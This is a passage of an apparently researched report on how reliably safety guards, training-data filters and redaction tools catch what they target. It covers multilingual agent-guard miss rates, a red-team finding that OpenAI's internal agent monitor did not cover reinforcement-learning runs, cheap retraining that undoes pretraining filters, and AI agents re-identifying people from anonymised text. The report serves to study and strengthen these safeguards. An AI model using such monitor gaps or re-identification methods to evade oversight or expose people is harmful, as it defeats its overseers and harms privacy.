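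The test used 1,220 actions in banking, travel and office tasks, 352 of them unsafe. The researchers translated only the user's instruction. They also made a version of the English instructions that differed only in spacing, to measure how often a trivial edit changes a guard's verdict. The next table gives the change from English, in percentage points, for five of the 19 guards.

| Guard | Recall: German | Turkish | Amharic | False alarms: German | Turkish | Amharic |
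|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −3.1 | −4.3 | −7.4 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | −2.6 | −3.1 | +0.3 | +3.6 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +4.7 | +4.1 | +5.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | not tested | −0.1 | +0.5 | not tested |

With Amharic instructions, Nemotron Nano missed about 26 more of the 352 unsafe actions. Every clear loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless actions instead. Among the guards below 13 billion parameters, verdicts changed more often in languages with less training data. The rate of changed verdicts was 1.5 percentage points above the background rate in French and 4.4 points above it in Amharic. Guards built specifically to supervise agents were the most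 sensitive.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same recall and false-alarm rate in all five languages as in English. Translating the user's instruction made no difference because the guard gave the same verdicts even when the researchers withheld the instruction. This protects it from translation effects, but also suggests that it makes no use of what the user asked for.

The exact figures are less certain than they appear. The test has only 58 different instructions, and a few of them caused most of the changes. One Turkish instruction raised the share of the agent's actions that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger treated separate runs of the agent as independent when they calculated their intervals, but many runs share an instruction, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The results still give operators reason to measure misses and false alarms separately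 in each language their users write.

### Estimating errors without reading the traffic

Some providers promise customers that no employee will read their prompts, which rules out labelling a sample of live traffic. In *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft study, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to estimate a guard's errors without such labels. They used labelled public data to train or instruct a second model to predict whether each of the guard's decisions was correct. To imitate unfamiliar live traffic, they held out each of 13 datasets in turn and tested the second model on it.

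The three guards in the study made many errors on these datasets:

| Guard | Average miss rate | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 49% | 6% |

The datasets include attacks hidden in documents and emails, which a general content filter may not be built to catch, so the guards' miss rates may be higher here than on ordinary harmful requests. The false alarms would be a serious problem in live use, because a chatbot with a 6% false alarm rate would refuse 600,000 of every 10 million harmless requests.

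Given ten labelled examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 84% accurate at judging whether Granite Guardian was right, compared with 58% for assuming it was always right. For GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which is more accurate than Granite Guardian, the best result was 83%, compared with 69% for assuming it was always right.

The method is useful for ranking decisions. An operator that accepts only the decisions the second model rates most reliable can keep 38% to 52% of all decisions, depending on the guard, with an error rate of 15%. Without ranking, the error rates were 33% to 44%. The operator could send the rest to a stronger model.

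The method doesn't work for estimating the overall error rate. Among the models that gave probabilities, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on average, so a filter that misses 5% of dangerous requests could easily look the same as one that misses 15%. For Granite Guardian, the method also did no better than trusting the guard on OpenOrca, the one dataset of ordinary harmless requests, which most live traffic resembles.

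Some privacy rules also bar software from reading the prompts. Faulkner and colleagues tried a version that used only a noisy numerical representation of each prompt. At an error rate of 10%, it could accept 14% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions and less than 2% of the other two guards' decisions. Providers that promise this level of privacy will still need labelled test requests to estimate how often their filters miss dangerous ones.

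### Filtering what a model learns from

Developers also filter the text a model learns from. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that remove harmful content and personal details from all of a model's pretraining data, the text used in the first and longest stage of training. The developer runs such a filter once, before training, so nobody can probe it with repeated requests. But it will always miss some harmful or personal text among hundreds of millions of documents, and the risk depends on how much, if anything, the model learns from that text.

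O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using harmless biology as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Their filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

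The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on one test of the stand-in knowledge, with no visible loss on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 305 million tokens of further training meant to restore the knowledge, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

The filter achieved this by removing a great deal of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a precision of 44% for the classifier at 98% recall, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A developer can accept such errors more easily than a hospital can, because removing harmless text from training data doesn't make a patient's record unreadable.

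Even if a filter removes every dangerous document from the training data, the model can still use dangerous information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Filtering therefore protects less when the model can search the web.

The resistance to further training is also modest in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with suitable text and the necessary skill could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 in computing time. They also filtered viral proteins out of the training data for biological models and found that restoring performance cost about $80 at most. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so the protection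 for such a model comes mainly from the difficulty of getting the missing data and skills.

### What a missed document can teach

The first few documents a filter misses seem to do the most damage. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The models quickly got better at Spanish when even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter.

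*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a later stage of training. A filter identifies examples that show an unwanted trait, such as giving harmful financial advice, so that a special training method can keep the model from adopting it. With a perfect filter, the measured leakage of the trait was about 22%. It rose to 30% when the filter missed 5% of those examples, which was only 60 of about 5,000 training examples. Leakage was 44% when the filter missed 25% and 59% when it missed 50%. False alarms made much less difference, which supports setting such filters for high recall.

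A model that already has broad knowledge may also learn more from each document. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from which a filter had removed about 97% of the material on Rust, a programming language, and then switched the filter off. The model closed three-quarters of the gap in its knowledge of Rust after reading only 13% as much Rust text as an unfiltered model had read to reach the same accuracy.

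Researchers disagree about what this means for larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite work showing that the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, which would mean that larger models need more accurate filters. But Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering became more effective as models grew. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, trained on text with medical words and phrases removed, handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also found that filtering improved with size, in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

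Part of the disagreement comes from what each side measures. Rathi and Radford compare filtered models with unfiltered ones, and the gap between them can widen even while the filtered models improve, if the unfiltered ones improve faster. In the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, going from the smallest model to the largest raised the unfiltered models' score on viral proteins by 0.196 and the filtered models' score by 0.071. The risk depends on what the filtered model can do, so a widening gap does not by itself show that misses matter less.

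Rathi and Radford found that labelling errors made filtering less effective, but that a poor classifier could still work well if they lowered its threshold and trained for long enough. As with redaction, lowering the threshold also removes more harmless text.

Shilov and colleagues tried a method designed to work even when the filter misses some documents. They reserved a small part of the network for text that the filter flagged and deleted that part after training. Missed documents tended to change the reserved part as well, so the deletion removed much of what the model had learned from them. In one test, the filter missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, but the model retained only about as much after the deletion as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The method slowed training by about 5%. The largest model tested had only 254 million parameters, so it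 is too early to rely on the method for large models.

*Deep Ignorance* and several of these studies use harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, and few vary the filter's miss rate directly. *DETER* (2026) found that a filtered model could match an unfiltered one on medical papers after being given another 100,000 tokens of them, about the length of a novel. Some of that recovery may come from learning the papers' style. The study also didn't vary its filter's accuracy. No one yet seems able to say how low the miss rate must be to keep a large model ignorant of a dangerous subject.

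Even a filter that caught every unsafe training picture might not stop an image generator from producing unsafe images. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained generators after a filter had removed every picture it rated unsafe from the training data. The generators still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. A stricter filter, which discarded another 14.7% of the pictures, lowered this only to 13.6%. Unsafe pictures that the filter missed may explain some of the remaining failures, but the generators can probably also combine harmless elements into something unsafe, much as a reader can combine harmless details to identify a person.

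### Unblurred faces in CommonPool

A filter can also miss personal details in training data, and in a large collection even a small miss rate can affect many people. CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web for training image models. Its creators used the face detector SCRFD to mark faces, and the download software blurs the marked areas unless the user turns blurring off. In their own test, the detector had a recall of 90.5%, slightly below the 93.8% of a commercial Amazon product.

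Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, ran Amazon's detector on 100,000 random images. It found a face in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. The researchers checked all of these by hand and confirmed real human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or false alarms. At that rate, the full collection would contain about 109 million images with real faces that SCRFD missed (95% interval 100 to 119 million).

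The true number is probably higher, because the count excludes faces that both detectors missed and images where SCRFD blurred one face but missed another. However, most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, which makes them hard to recognise.

Of the 854 images, 52 came with a name, 155 came with a location, and 48 showed a child. At the same rate, the full collection would contain about 6.7 million images with both an unblurred face and a name. Blurring the face might not have been enough to protect these people, since their names would have stayed in the caption or the picture.

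As with rare surnames, some people may be missed more often than others. The missed faces were in darker images on average and appeared younger. Hong and colleagues note that this may be related to known problems detecting darker skin, although brightness is a crude measure and the age estimates came from Amazon's software.

By the time of the audit, people had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets about 2.2 million times. The creators could mark the faces that the blurring missed for future users, but that would not blur them in existing copies or change models already trained on those copies.

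## What privacy law requires of imperfect anonymisation

Privacy law doesn't require perfect anonymisation, but it seldom sets a numerical limit on the risk it allows. The main European and US guidance contains no maximum miss rate for redaction software. Regulators ask whether someone could identify a person from the data, so an organisation that knows its software's miss rate still has to work out whether the details it misses could identify the people in its records.

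### The European draft guidelines

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data, so it does not restrict sharing it. But an organisation that calls data anonymous when it isn't can be fined. Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million for this mistake.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* on 7 July 2026, updating an opinion from 2014. Under the draft, data is personal if it relates to someone whom a reader could identify by means "reasonably likely to be used". Distinguishing a person from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently counts as identification, even if the reader never learns their name.

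The chance of identifying someone must be "insignificant" in reality, though it need not be zero, a standard the Board takes from the EU's highest court. A way of identifying someone may not count if it is impossible, takes disproportionate time, cost and labour, or if the law effectively prevents people from using it.

The Board proposes three criteria for checking a dataset:

- **No record isolation.** No combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
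- **No linkage.** Nobody can match a record to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to deduce something about an identifiable person that affects their interests and that general knowledge would not have revealed.

The third criterion covers leaks that no redaction model could catch. In one of the Board's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them earn €480,000 together, so anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. By contrast, a bank that learns from old loans which kinds of borrower tend to default, then applies the lesson to a new customer, has not violated the criterion, because the new customer was never in the data.

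A dataset that meets all three criteria is anonymous. One that fails any of them may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to investigate further. Clinical notes nearly always need this investigation, because hardly any two patients share the same combination of symptoms, dates and events. The invented home-visit note fails the first criterion for this reason, and it also fails the second if a local newspaper once profiled the island's only vet.

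Organisations can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the simplified approach, they ignore differences between readers and ask whether anyone could identify a person with any information that might be available. This is cautious, but it may lead them to treat anonymous data as personal. Under the contextual approach, they consider separately what each likely reader knows and can do. This follows the legal standard more closely, but an organisation that overlooks one reader's abilities may wrongly conclude that its data is anonymous. The Board suggests starting with the simplified approach and examining any problems it reveals with the contextual one.

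Under the contextual approach, the same notes can be personal data for a hospital and anonymous for an independent research institute that receives them. They are still personal data for a contractor acting on the hospital's instructions, because the hospital's ability to identify patients also counts for the contractor. By the same reasoning, contractors who rate redacted chats for OpenAI would be handling personal data under the GDPR if OpenAI could still identify the users.

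### What a 0.5% miss rate means under the draft

Under paragraph 36 of the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it. Otherwise, the organisation must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data, unless it handles the anonymous and personal parts separately. Under paragraph 87, an identification technique can be successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset.

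Suppose a redaction model misses 0.5% of identifiers, each independently, and every note contains 16. If a single leftover identifier made a dataset personal, the model could not reliably anonymise even ten notes:

| Notes in the dataset | Expected notes with a leftover | Chance that no note has one | Miss rate needed for a 95% chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 92% | 1 in 312 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 1 in 3,120 |
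| 100 | 7.7 | 0.03% | 1 in 31,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 77,000 | practically zero | 1 in 312 million |

By the rule of three, supporting a miss rate of 1 in 312 million would require testing the model on about 936 million identifiers without a miss. The million notes contain only 16 million identifiers.

This reading is too strict, because most leftovers don't identify anyone. In the Greek test of Morpheus, 3 of the 210 notes with leftovers contained a complete patient-linked value, such as a surname or a relative's telephone number. At that rate, about 1,100 of the 77,000 notes would contain one. But under paragraph 36, one identifiable patient seems to be enough for the whole dataset to fail. The EDPB also lists datasets containing a person's name, email address or telephone number as simple cases that are clearly not anonymous. The hospital can't set those notes aside, because it doesn't know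 which ones they are.

It is unclear from paragraph 36 whether the risk to each patient should be measured before or after the software runs. Beforehand, a patient with one note has about a 0.11% chance of being among the 1,100, which the hospital might argue is insignificant. Afterwards, those 1,100 people may be easy to identify, while most of the others are much safer. Measuring the risk afterwards seems the more natural reading, because the test concerns the data that people will receive, and a low average miss rate doesn't make a named patient harder to recognise.

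Another of the Board's examples gives the hospital a better argument. In it, an analyst estimates the salary of every employee in a large organisation. Only one of the estimates is reliable, and the analyst can't tell which. The Board concludes that this does not violate the no-inference criterion, because the analyst would only be guessing.

Replacing detected names with realistic fakes similarly makes it uncertain whether any name left in the text is real, so two hospitals with the same miss rate could have different legal positions if only one uses fakes. This depends on how well the fakes hide the real names the model missed, and a parrot attack could expose many of them.

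Controlling access helps more with indirect identifiers than with missed names. A researcher who cannot take notes out of a secure environment or search the web from inside it may be unable to find out who the island's vet was, but would need no other information to identify a patient whose full name and address had been missed. The Board also warns that contracts should only complement technical measures, since the parties can revise or ignore a contract.

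### Motives, AI agents and reassessment

An organisation may have to consider readers such as rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals. Which ones matter depends on the data and who might receive it. The Board cautions against assuming that any of them lacks motivation, because motives change and people can identify someone by accident.

This affects the earlier calculation for a million hospital notes, which used an invented 1-in-10,000 chance that someone would exploit an exposed note. A hospital could defend a low figure with evidence about its access controls, or about the costs and risks an intruder would face. Its case would be weaker if it only asserted that researchers have no reason to look.

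The argument that identifying people costs too much is also getting weaker. The EDPB expects AI, "especially agentic AI", to reduce the time and money needed to identify people, including by gathering public information from several places. Li's attempts to identify scientists in Anthropic's interviews cost less than $0.50 each, which is too little to count as disproportionate effort.

The Board therefore recommends that contextual assessments include "adequate safety margins" for future changes in readers' abilities, but it does not specify how large the margins should be. It also calls periodic reassessment good practice. If the chance of identification is no longer insignificant, the data becomes personal again, and the organisation is accountable for any further processing of it. An organisation cannot withdraw text it has already published, so it needs a larger margin from the start.

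In May, before the Board adopted the draft, its chair, Talus (2026), sent the European Commission comments on plans to anonymise the search data that Google must share with competing search engines. Talus stressed that the comments were "highly contextual" and that the same measures might not be enough elsewhere. According to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, the Board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for click data that it considered highly unique. That is hard to reconcile with a cautious view of contracts, although the Commission's power to impose and monitor the measures may explain part of the difference.

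The EDPB took comments on the guidelines until 30 October 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version. The law firm SKW Schwarz expected many submissions because EU lawmakers are also discussing the concept of personal data in a separate package, the Digital Omnibus. *Anonymisation After SRB*, in the newsletter digidata, welcomes the contextual approach but considers the framework too burdensome to make things much simpler in practice.

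In *It's all 'relative'*, Chatzitheodorou points to a difficulty with assessing one recipient at a time. A laboratory can keep a genetic dataset away from a patient's relatives, but someone else might still use the relatives' genetic information to identify the patient. Family details in clinical notes raise a similar problem, since a recipient who has never met the patient may be able to find the patient's daughter online.

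### The two US health-privacy routes

US health-privacy rules give hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify records. HHS, the US health department, explains both in its official guidance.

Safe Harbor requires the organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state and every part of a date except the year. The last item is "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

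Under the second route, expert determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of the expected recipients identifying a patient is "very small", even if they combine the data with other information reasonably available to them. The expert must document the analysis but doesn't need a particular degree. HHS sets no numerical level for "very small", because the risk depends on the data and its setting. HHS notes that voter registration lists were free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same patient data could be riskier in North Carolina.

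HHS applies the Safe Harbor list to free text as well as database fields. An organisation must remove a listed identifier wherever it appears "if it is recognizable as an identifier". In one example, a hospital must remove a note's mention that the patient is Executive Vice President of the state university. In another, the hospital may keep the words "Newark, NJ" where they stand alone in a patient's intake notes, because they could refer to the patient's home, a previous doctor or the site of a car accident.

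The university example shows that removing names and numbers is not always enough. "The only vet on the island" is probably a unique identifying characteristic too, but Privacy Filter has no category for it. A hospital could therefore measure perfect recall on the tool's categories and still fail Safe Harbor.

The guidance sets no acceptable miss rate. On a literal reading, a note that keeps a patient's recognisable name fails Safe Harbor, however high the software's average recall. HHS also rules out fragments such as initials and the last four digits of a social security number. Most of the patient-linked leftovers in the Greek notes were months and years, and Safe Harbor allows only the year. If the US rules applied, probably all 52 notes with a patient-linked leftover would fail, not just the three with a complete value.

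Safe Harbor is less strict than many benchmarks about staff names, which it does not explicitly require hospitals to remove. Nearly all the names in the Oxford records belonged to staff, so a single recall figure for those names would be almost useless for judging compliance with the rule.

The requirement to remove the listed identifiers makes no allowance for a hospital that made a reasonable effort to find them all. HHS comes closest to such an allowance in an example about a former university president, where it mentions a "sufficient good faith effort" to remove the patient's occupation, but that example concerns the separate actual-knowledge condition.

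Actual knowledge means clear and direct knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Reading studies of re-identification does not by itself amount to actual knowledge. A US hospital could therefore rely on Safe Harbor even if it knew that language models had identified people from similar text. The EDPB, however, would expect a European hospital to consider such attacks.

Expert determination suits an imperfect model better, because the expert can include the model's misses in the risk estimate. The earlier calculation for a million notes gave 0.6 expected identifications in a locked-down system and 60 on the public internet. An expert might reasonably call the first risk very small and reject the second. However, HHS also expects experts to look for the record most vulnerable to identification, which an average can hide.

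Some experts put a time limit on their findings because technology and public information change. When the limit passes, data the hospital has already shared does not automatically lose its de-identified status, but an expert should review future releases. This gives a hospital more certainty than the European draft does, but it also leaves patients with more of the risk from improving models.

### The UK's motivated intruder

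The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends testing anonymised data against a "motivated intruder", a competent outsider like the one in Anthropic's threat model. The intruder starts without prior knowledge of the people in the data, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. The basic test does not assume hacking skills, specialist equipment or a willingness to commit burglary.

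A text that still contains a full name would fail this test almost immediately, since the intruder only has to look the person up. Whether indirect identifiers reveal someone depends more on what the public can find. Language models with web search are now an ordinary public resource, so a text that passed the test five years ago might fail today even though the rules have not changed.

Under both the UK test and the European draft, an organisation shouldn't assume that readers will be uninterested. The two differ more over what a reader already knows. The UK test's motivated intruder has to find out that the island had only one vet, while a neighbour, whom the EDPB lists among possible readers, already knows. A hospital could therefore pass the UK test and still have to explain, under the European draft, why no neighbour would see its notes.

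The test is practical because an organisation can run it by paying people to attack a sample of its documents, but a failed attack does not set an upper limit on the risk.

### A numerical threshold for medicines data

Medicines regulators come closest to setting a fixed limit on re-identification risk. The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada publish clinical reports that drug companies submit, after the companies anonymise the information about trial participants. Both regulators recommend a threshold of 0.09, or about 1 in 11, for the probability of re-identifying a participant.

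The number comes from the size of the group a participant can hide in. If 11 people share the same age band, sex, country and other identifying details, someone who knows those details about a participant has a 1-in-11 chance of picking the right record:

risk = 1 / number of people who share the details

If a trial had 1,100 participants in groups of 11, an attacker who knew everyone's details and guessed once for each person would be right about 100 times and wrong about 1,000 times, and couldn't tell which guesses were right. On the reasoning in the EDPB's salary example, such guesses would not amount to identification, even though a 9% risk may not sound insignificant.

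The calculation assumes that the company has removed all the direct identifiers. If a redaction model leaves a participant's full name in a report, that person's risk is close to 100%, and the size of the group no longer matters. Whether the threshold detects this depends on how the company applies it. Suppose 0.11% of participants keep a name and everyone else is in a group of 11:

average risk = 0.0011 × 1 + 0.9989 × 1/11 = 9.2%

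The missed names barely change the average, which would be 9.1% without them, but they raise the highest individual risk from 9.1% to nearly 100%. A limit on the highest risk, unlike a limit on the average, therefore protects the people whose names the model missed.

HHS describes the same idea by its technical name, k-anonymity, where k is the size of the smallest group. It does not set a value of k for US health data, for the same reason that it sets no number for "very small".

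### The order to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they sought chat logs to see how ChatGPT had used their work. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, and a judge weighs the need for it against the burden of producing it and the loss of privacy. The judge therefore had to decide whether the safeguards were adequate for this case, not whether the logs met a legal definition of anonymity.

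In July 2025, the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million instead and said it would remove personal and other private information with a custom de-identification tool. The publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

In October, OpenAI changed its position and proposed searching the 20 million conversations for material related to the publishers' works and handing over only the matches, which it said would protect users better. The next day, the publishers asked the court for the whole sample.

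Magistrate Judge Wang sided with the publishers in *Order* on 7 November 2025. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why two safeguards did not adequately protect users' privacy: the court's existing protective order, which restricts the use of evidence, and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" of the logs. The publishers had pointed out that OpenAI had already spent two and a half months on the de-identification. Wang also noted that another judge had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of five million records in a case brought by music publishers.

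OpenAI objected that no court it knew of had ordered the wholesale production of personal information on this scale. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), the company argued that courts do not allow plaintiffs suing Google to search the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users regardless of relevance.

District Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he agreed that three safeguards were enough: the reduction from tens of billions of stored conversations to 20 million, the de-identification, and the protective order. He found that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, and that no authority required the court to choose the least burdensome way of producing the evidence. OpenAI had relied on a case about secret wiretaps, but Stein found that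 case different because ChatGPT users had given their messages to the company voluntarily.

The three safeguards reduce different parts of the earlier formula for expected identifications, so it was sensible to consider them together. A smaller sample means fewer documents, de-identification lowers the chance that an identifier remains in a document, and the protective order lowers the chance that someone with access misuses it. Neither Wang's order nor the National Law Review's account of Stein's ruling gives a miss rate for the custom tool, so the size of the remaining risk is unclear.

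Suppose, for illustration, that the tool left a name in one of every 1,000 conversations. The sample would contain 20,000 conversations with a leftover name. The original request for 120 million would have contained 120,000, so the smaller sample would have reduced the number by 100,000 without any improvement in the software. Many of the leftover names might belong to people other than the user, such as a relative or a colleague. Stein's point about voluntary disclosure is weaker for them because they never chose to give OpenAI anything.

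Checking for leaks at this rate would take a fairly large sample. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and found no names, the upper limit under the rule of three would still be 20,000 affected conversations. To lower that limit to 1,000, they would have to read about 60,000 conversations and find no names.

The next problem was over-redaction. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*, report that on 15 January Wang told OpenAI to redo the redactions quickly and with a lighter touch. The judge was in effect asking for a different balance between redacting too much and redacting too little. Measurements of both errors would have shown how much privacy was lost by the change.

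Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce another 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text. At the same illustrative leak rate, these logs would add 88,000 conversations with a leftover name, more than four times as many as in the first sample.

The publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI in July. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company pushed them and the court into accepting the 20 million sample by misdescribing large collections of conversations that it had already de-identified and could search. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that by 2 November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright dispute without a trial.

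## How regulators and laboratories could certify a model-based safeguard

A judge or regulator deciding whether a redaction tool is good enough could ask for a certificate, meaning a signed statement from a competent tester of what the safeguard achieved and under what conditions. The certificate could cover the model, the whole process in one setting, or one release. Test results provide the strongest support for certifying a release and the weakest for certifying a model.

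### A model, a process or a release

One certificate cannot cover every use of a model, because the model's recall varies too much with the text and the instructions. OpenAI's Privacy Filter did far worse on Dutch hospital notes than on its main benchmark. The California program bc2 leaked much less after Walia and colleagues rewrote its instructions, but both versions used GPT-4.1, so a certificate for GPT-4.1 would have covered both. Benchmark scores are still useful for choosing which models to try.

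A certificate for a process would cover every step between the original document and the reader, including text extraction, instructions, any second detector and human review. Ordinary software provides some of the protection. For example, bc2 rejects a narrative and tries again if the model has changed more than about 10% of the characters, not counting the intended redactions.

Faults outside the model can also matter more than its recall. METR and Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that the system was not covering reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. Running the monitoring model on sample transcripts would not have revealed that gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly that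 many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

A process certificate applies only where the tested process is used, and only while new documents resemble the tested ones. In California, 29 of the 58 counties reported using bc2 and 17 reported using something else, so the validation of bc2 covers at most half the counties.

The documents in a release already exist, so a tester can randomly sample the notes that readers will receive, without assuming that next year's notes will be similar. If the tester counts whole notes, the sample's upper limit on the share of notes with a miss holds even if misses cluster by author or template, because the notes are chosen at random. A laboratory can't do this for a request filter, because future requests don't exist yet and some people will write theirs to defeat the filter. It can only certify the process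 for a limited period.

### The parts of a defensible certificate

A certificate should name the collection it covers and state how many failures that matter to the people in it could remain, such as "at most 520 of these 100,000 discharge notes still contain a patient's full name, telephone number or street address". A claim like "98% accurate" is too vague to check. If patients have several notes each, the certificate should also state how many patients are affected.

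The certificate also has to describe the adversary. The EDPB suggests first asking whom the data is supposed to be anonymous to. It cites a case in which the EU's highest court held that the assessment of a press release had to consider investigative journalists, because press releases are meant for journalists. For a request filter, the description should include how many tries and accounts the adversary has.

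The operating point is the exact model versions, instructions and thresholds, along with how much harmless text the safeguard removes at those settings. If a certificate doesn't specify it, a vendor could test a high-recall configuration, and a hospital could then switch to one that keeps more of the text readable but misses more identifiers.

The tester should report the miss rate as an upper limit, along with the number of cases tested and misses found. If the safeguard has several layers, the tester should measure what gets past all of them together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. The allowance for correlated errors should cover the people who check the output as well as the models, since a name that two models missed may also be hard for a person to notice.

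A re-identification test covers the indirect identifiers that a miss rate leaves out. AI agents with web search can try to identify the people in a random sample, and the organisation can check their answers against the true identities. Wrong names count too, because a false match can harm a stranger. The tester should also attack the release as a whole, since figures that are harmless separately can together reveal a hidden one. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the publisher suppresses the remaining category for being too small, a reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration.

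The certificate should state who can read the text, whether they can copy it, and whether they can search the web while reading, because the risk depends on these limits on access.

Monitoring a process that keeps producing new documents requires a sample size and a trigger for investigation. Suppose a hospital's certificate allows full identifiers in 0.5% of notes, and its reviewers notice half of the affected notes. If the hospital reads 1,000 notes each quarter and investigates whenever reviewers find six or more affected notes, it has about a 4% chance of a false alarm at the permitted rate and about a 93% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. A trigger of one would be useless, because reviewers would find at least one affected note in most quarters even if the rate had not changed.

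The certificate should expire on a fixed date, or earlier if a stated condition changes. Anthropic sets such a condition in its threat model. It dismisses the risk of combining several studies because each draws its own random sample, but says it would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time. The EDPB's draft is less strict about old assessments. Organisations that judged a dataset anonymous under the 2014 opinion don't have to repeat the assessment, although the EDPB recommends doing so periodically.

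When someone finds a miss, the organisation should suspend access to the affected text, find out who received it, and search the rest of the release for the same pattern. European law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the organisation changes the software in response, it needs a fresh sample.

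### A certificate for 100,000 notes

Suppose four hospitals want to give approved researchers 100,000 discharge notes, each about a different patient. Two detectors have removed the identifiers they found, and the researchers will work inside a locked-down system. The figures in this example are invented.

1. **Leftover direct identifiers.** Reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen notes after redaction. Three still contain a patient's full name, telephone number or street address. The 95% upper limit for three misses is 7.75 / 3,000, or 0.26%.
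2. **Misses by the reviewers.** The reviewers noticed 90% of the fake identifiers that the hospitals had planted. Real leftovers have already got past two detectors, so they may be harder to see. The certificate assumes that the reviewers notice only half of the affected notes, which doubles the limit to 0.52%, or about 520 patients.
3. **Indirect identifiers.** The hospitals mask the three leftovers and have an AI agent with web search attack the same 3,000 notes. It names nobody correctly, so the rule of three gives a limit of 0.1%, or 100 patients. The certificate multiplies this by five to allow for better models and better-informed readers, which makes 500.
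4. **Exposed patients.** The total is at most about 1,020, counting anyone in both groups twice.
5. **Expected identifications.** If the chance that someone with access identifies any given exposed patient is 1 in 10,000, the expected number is 0.1.

This testing is affordable. At three minutes a note, two reviewers would need about 300 hours in total, and 3,000 attacks at $2 each would cost $6,000. The agent's web searches would reveal details from the notes, so the hospitals would need a search provider that keeps queries confidential.

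The next table changes one assumption at a time.

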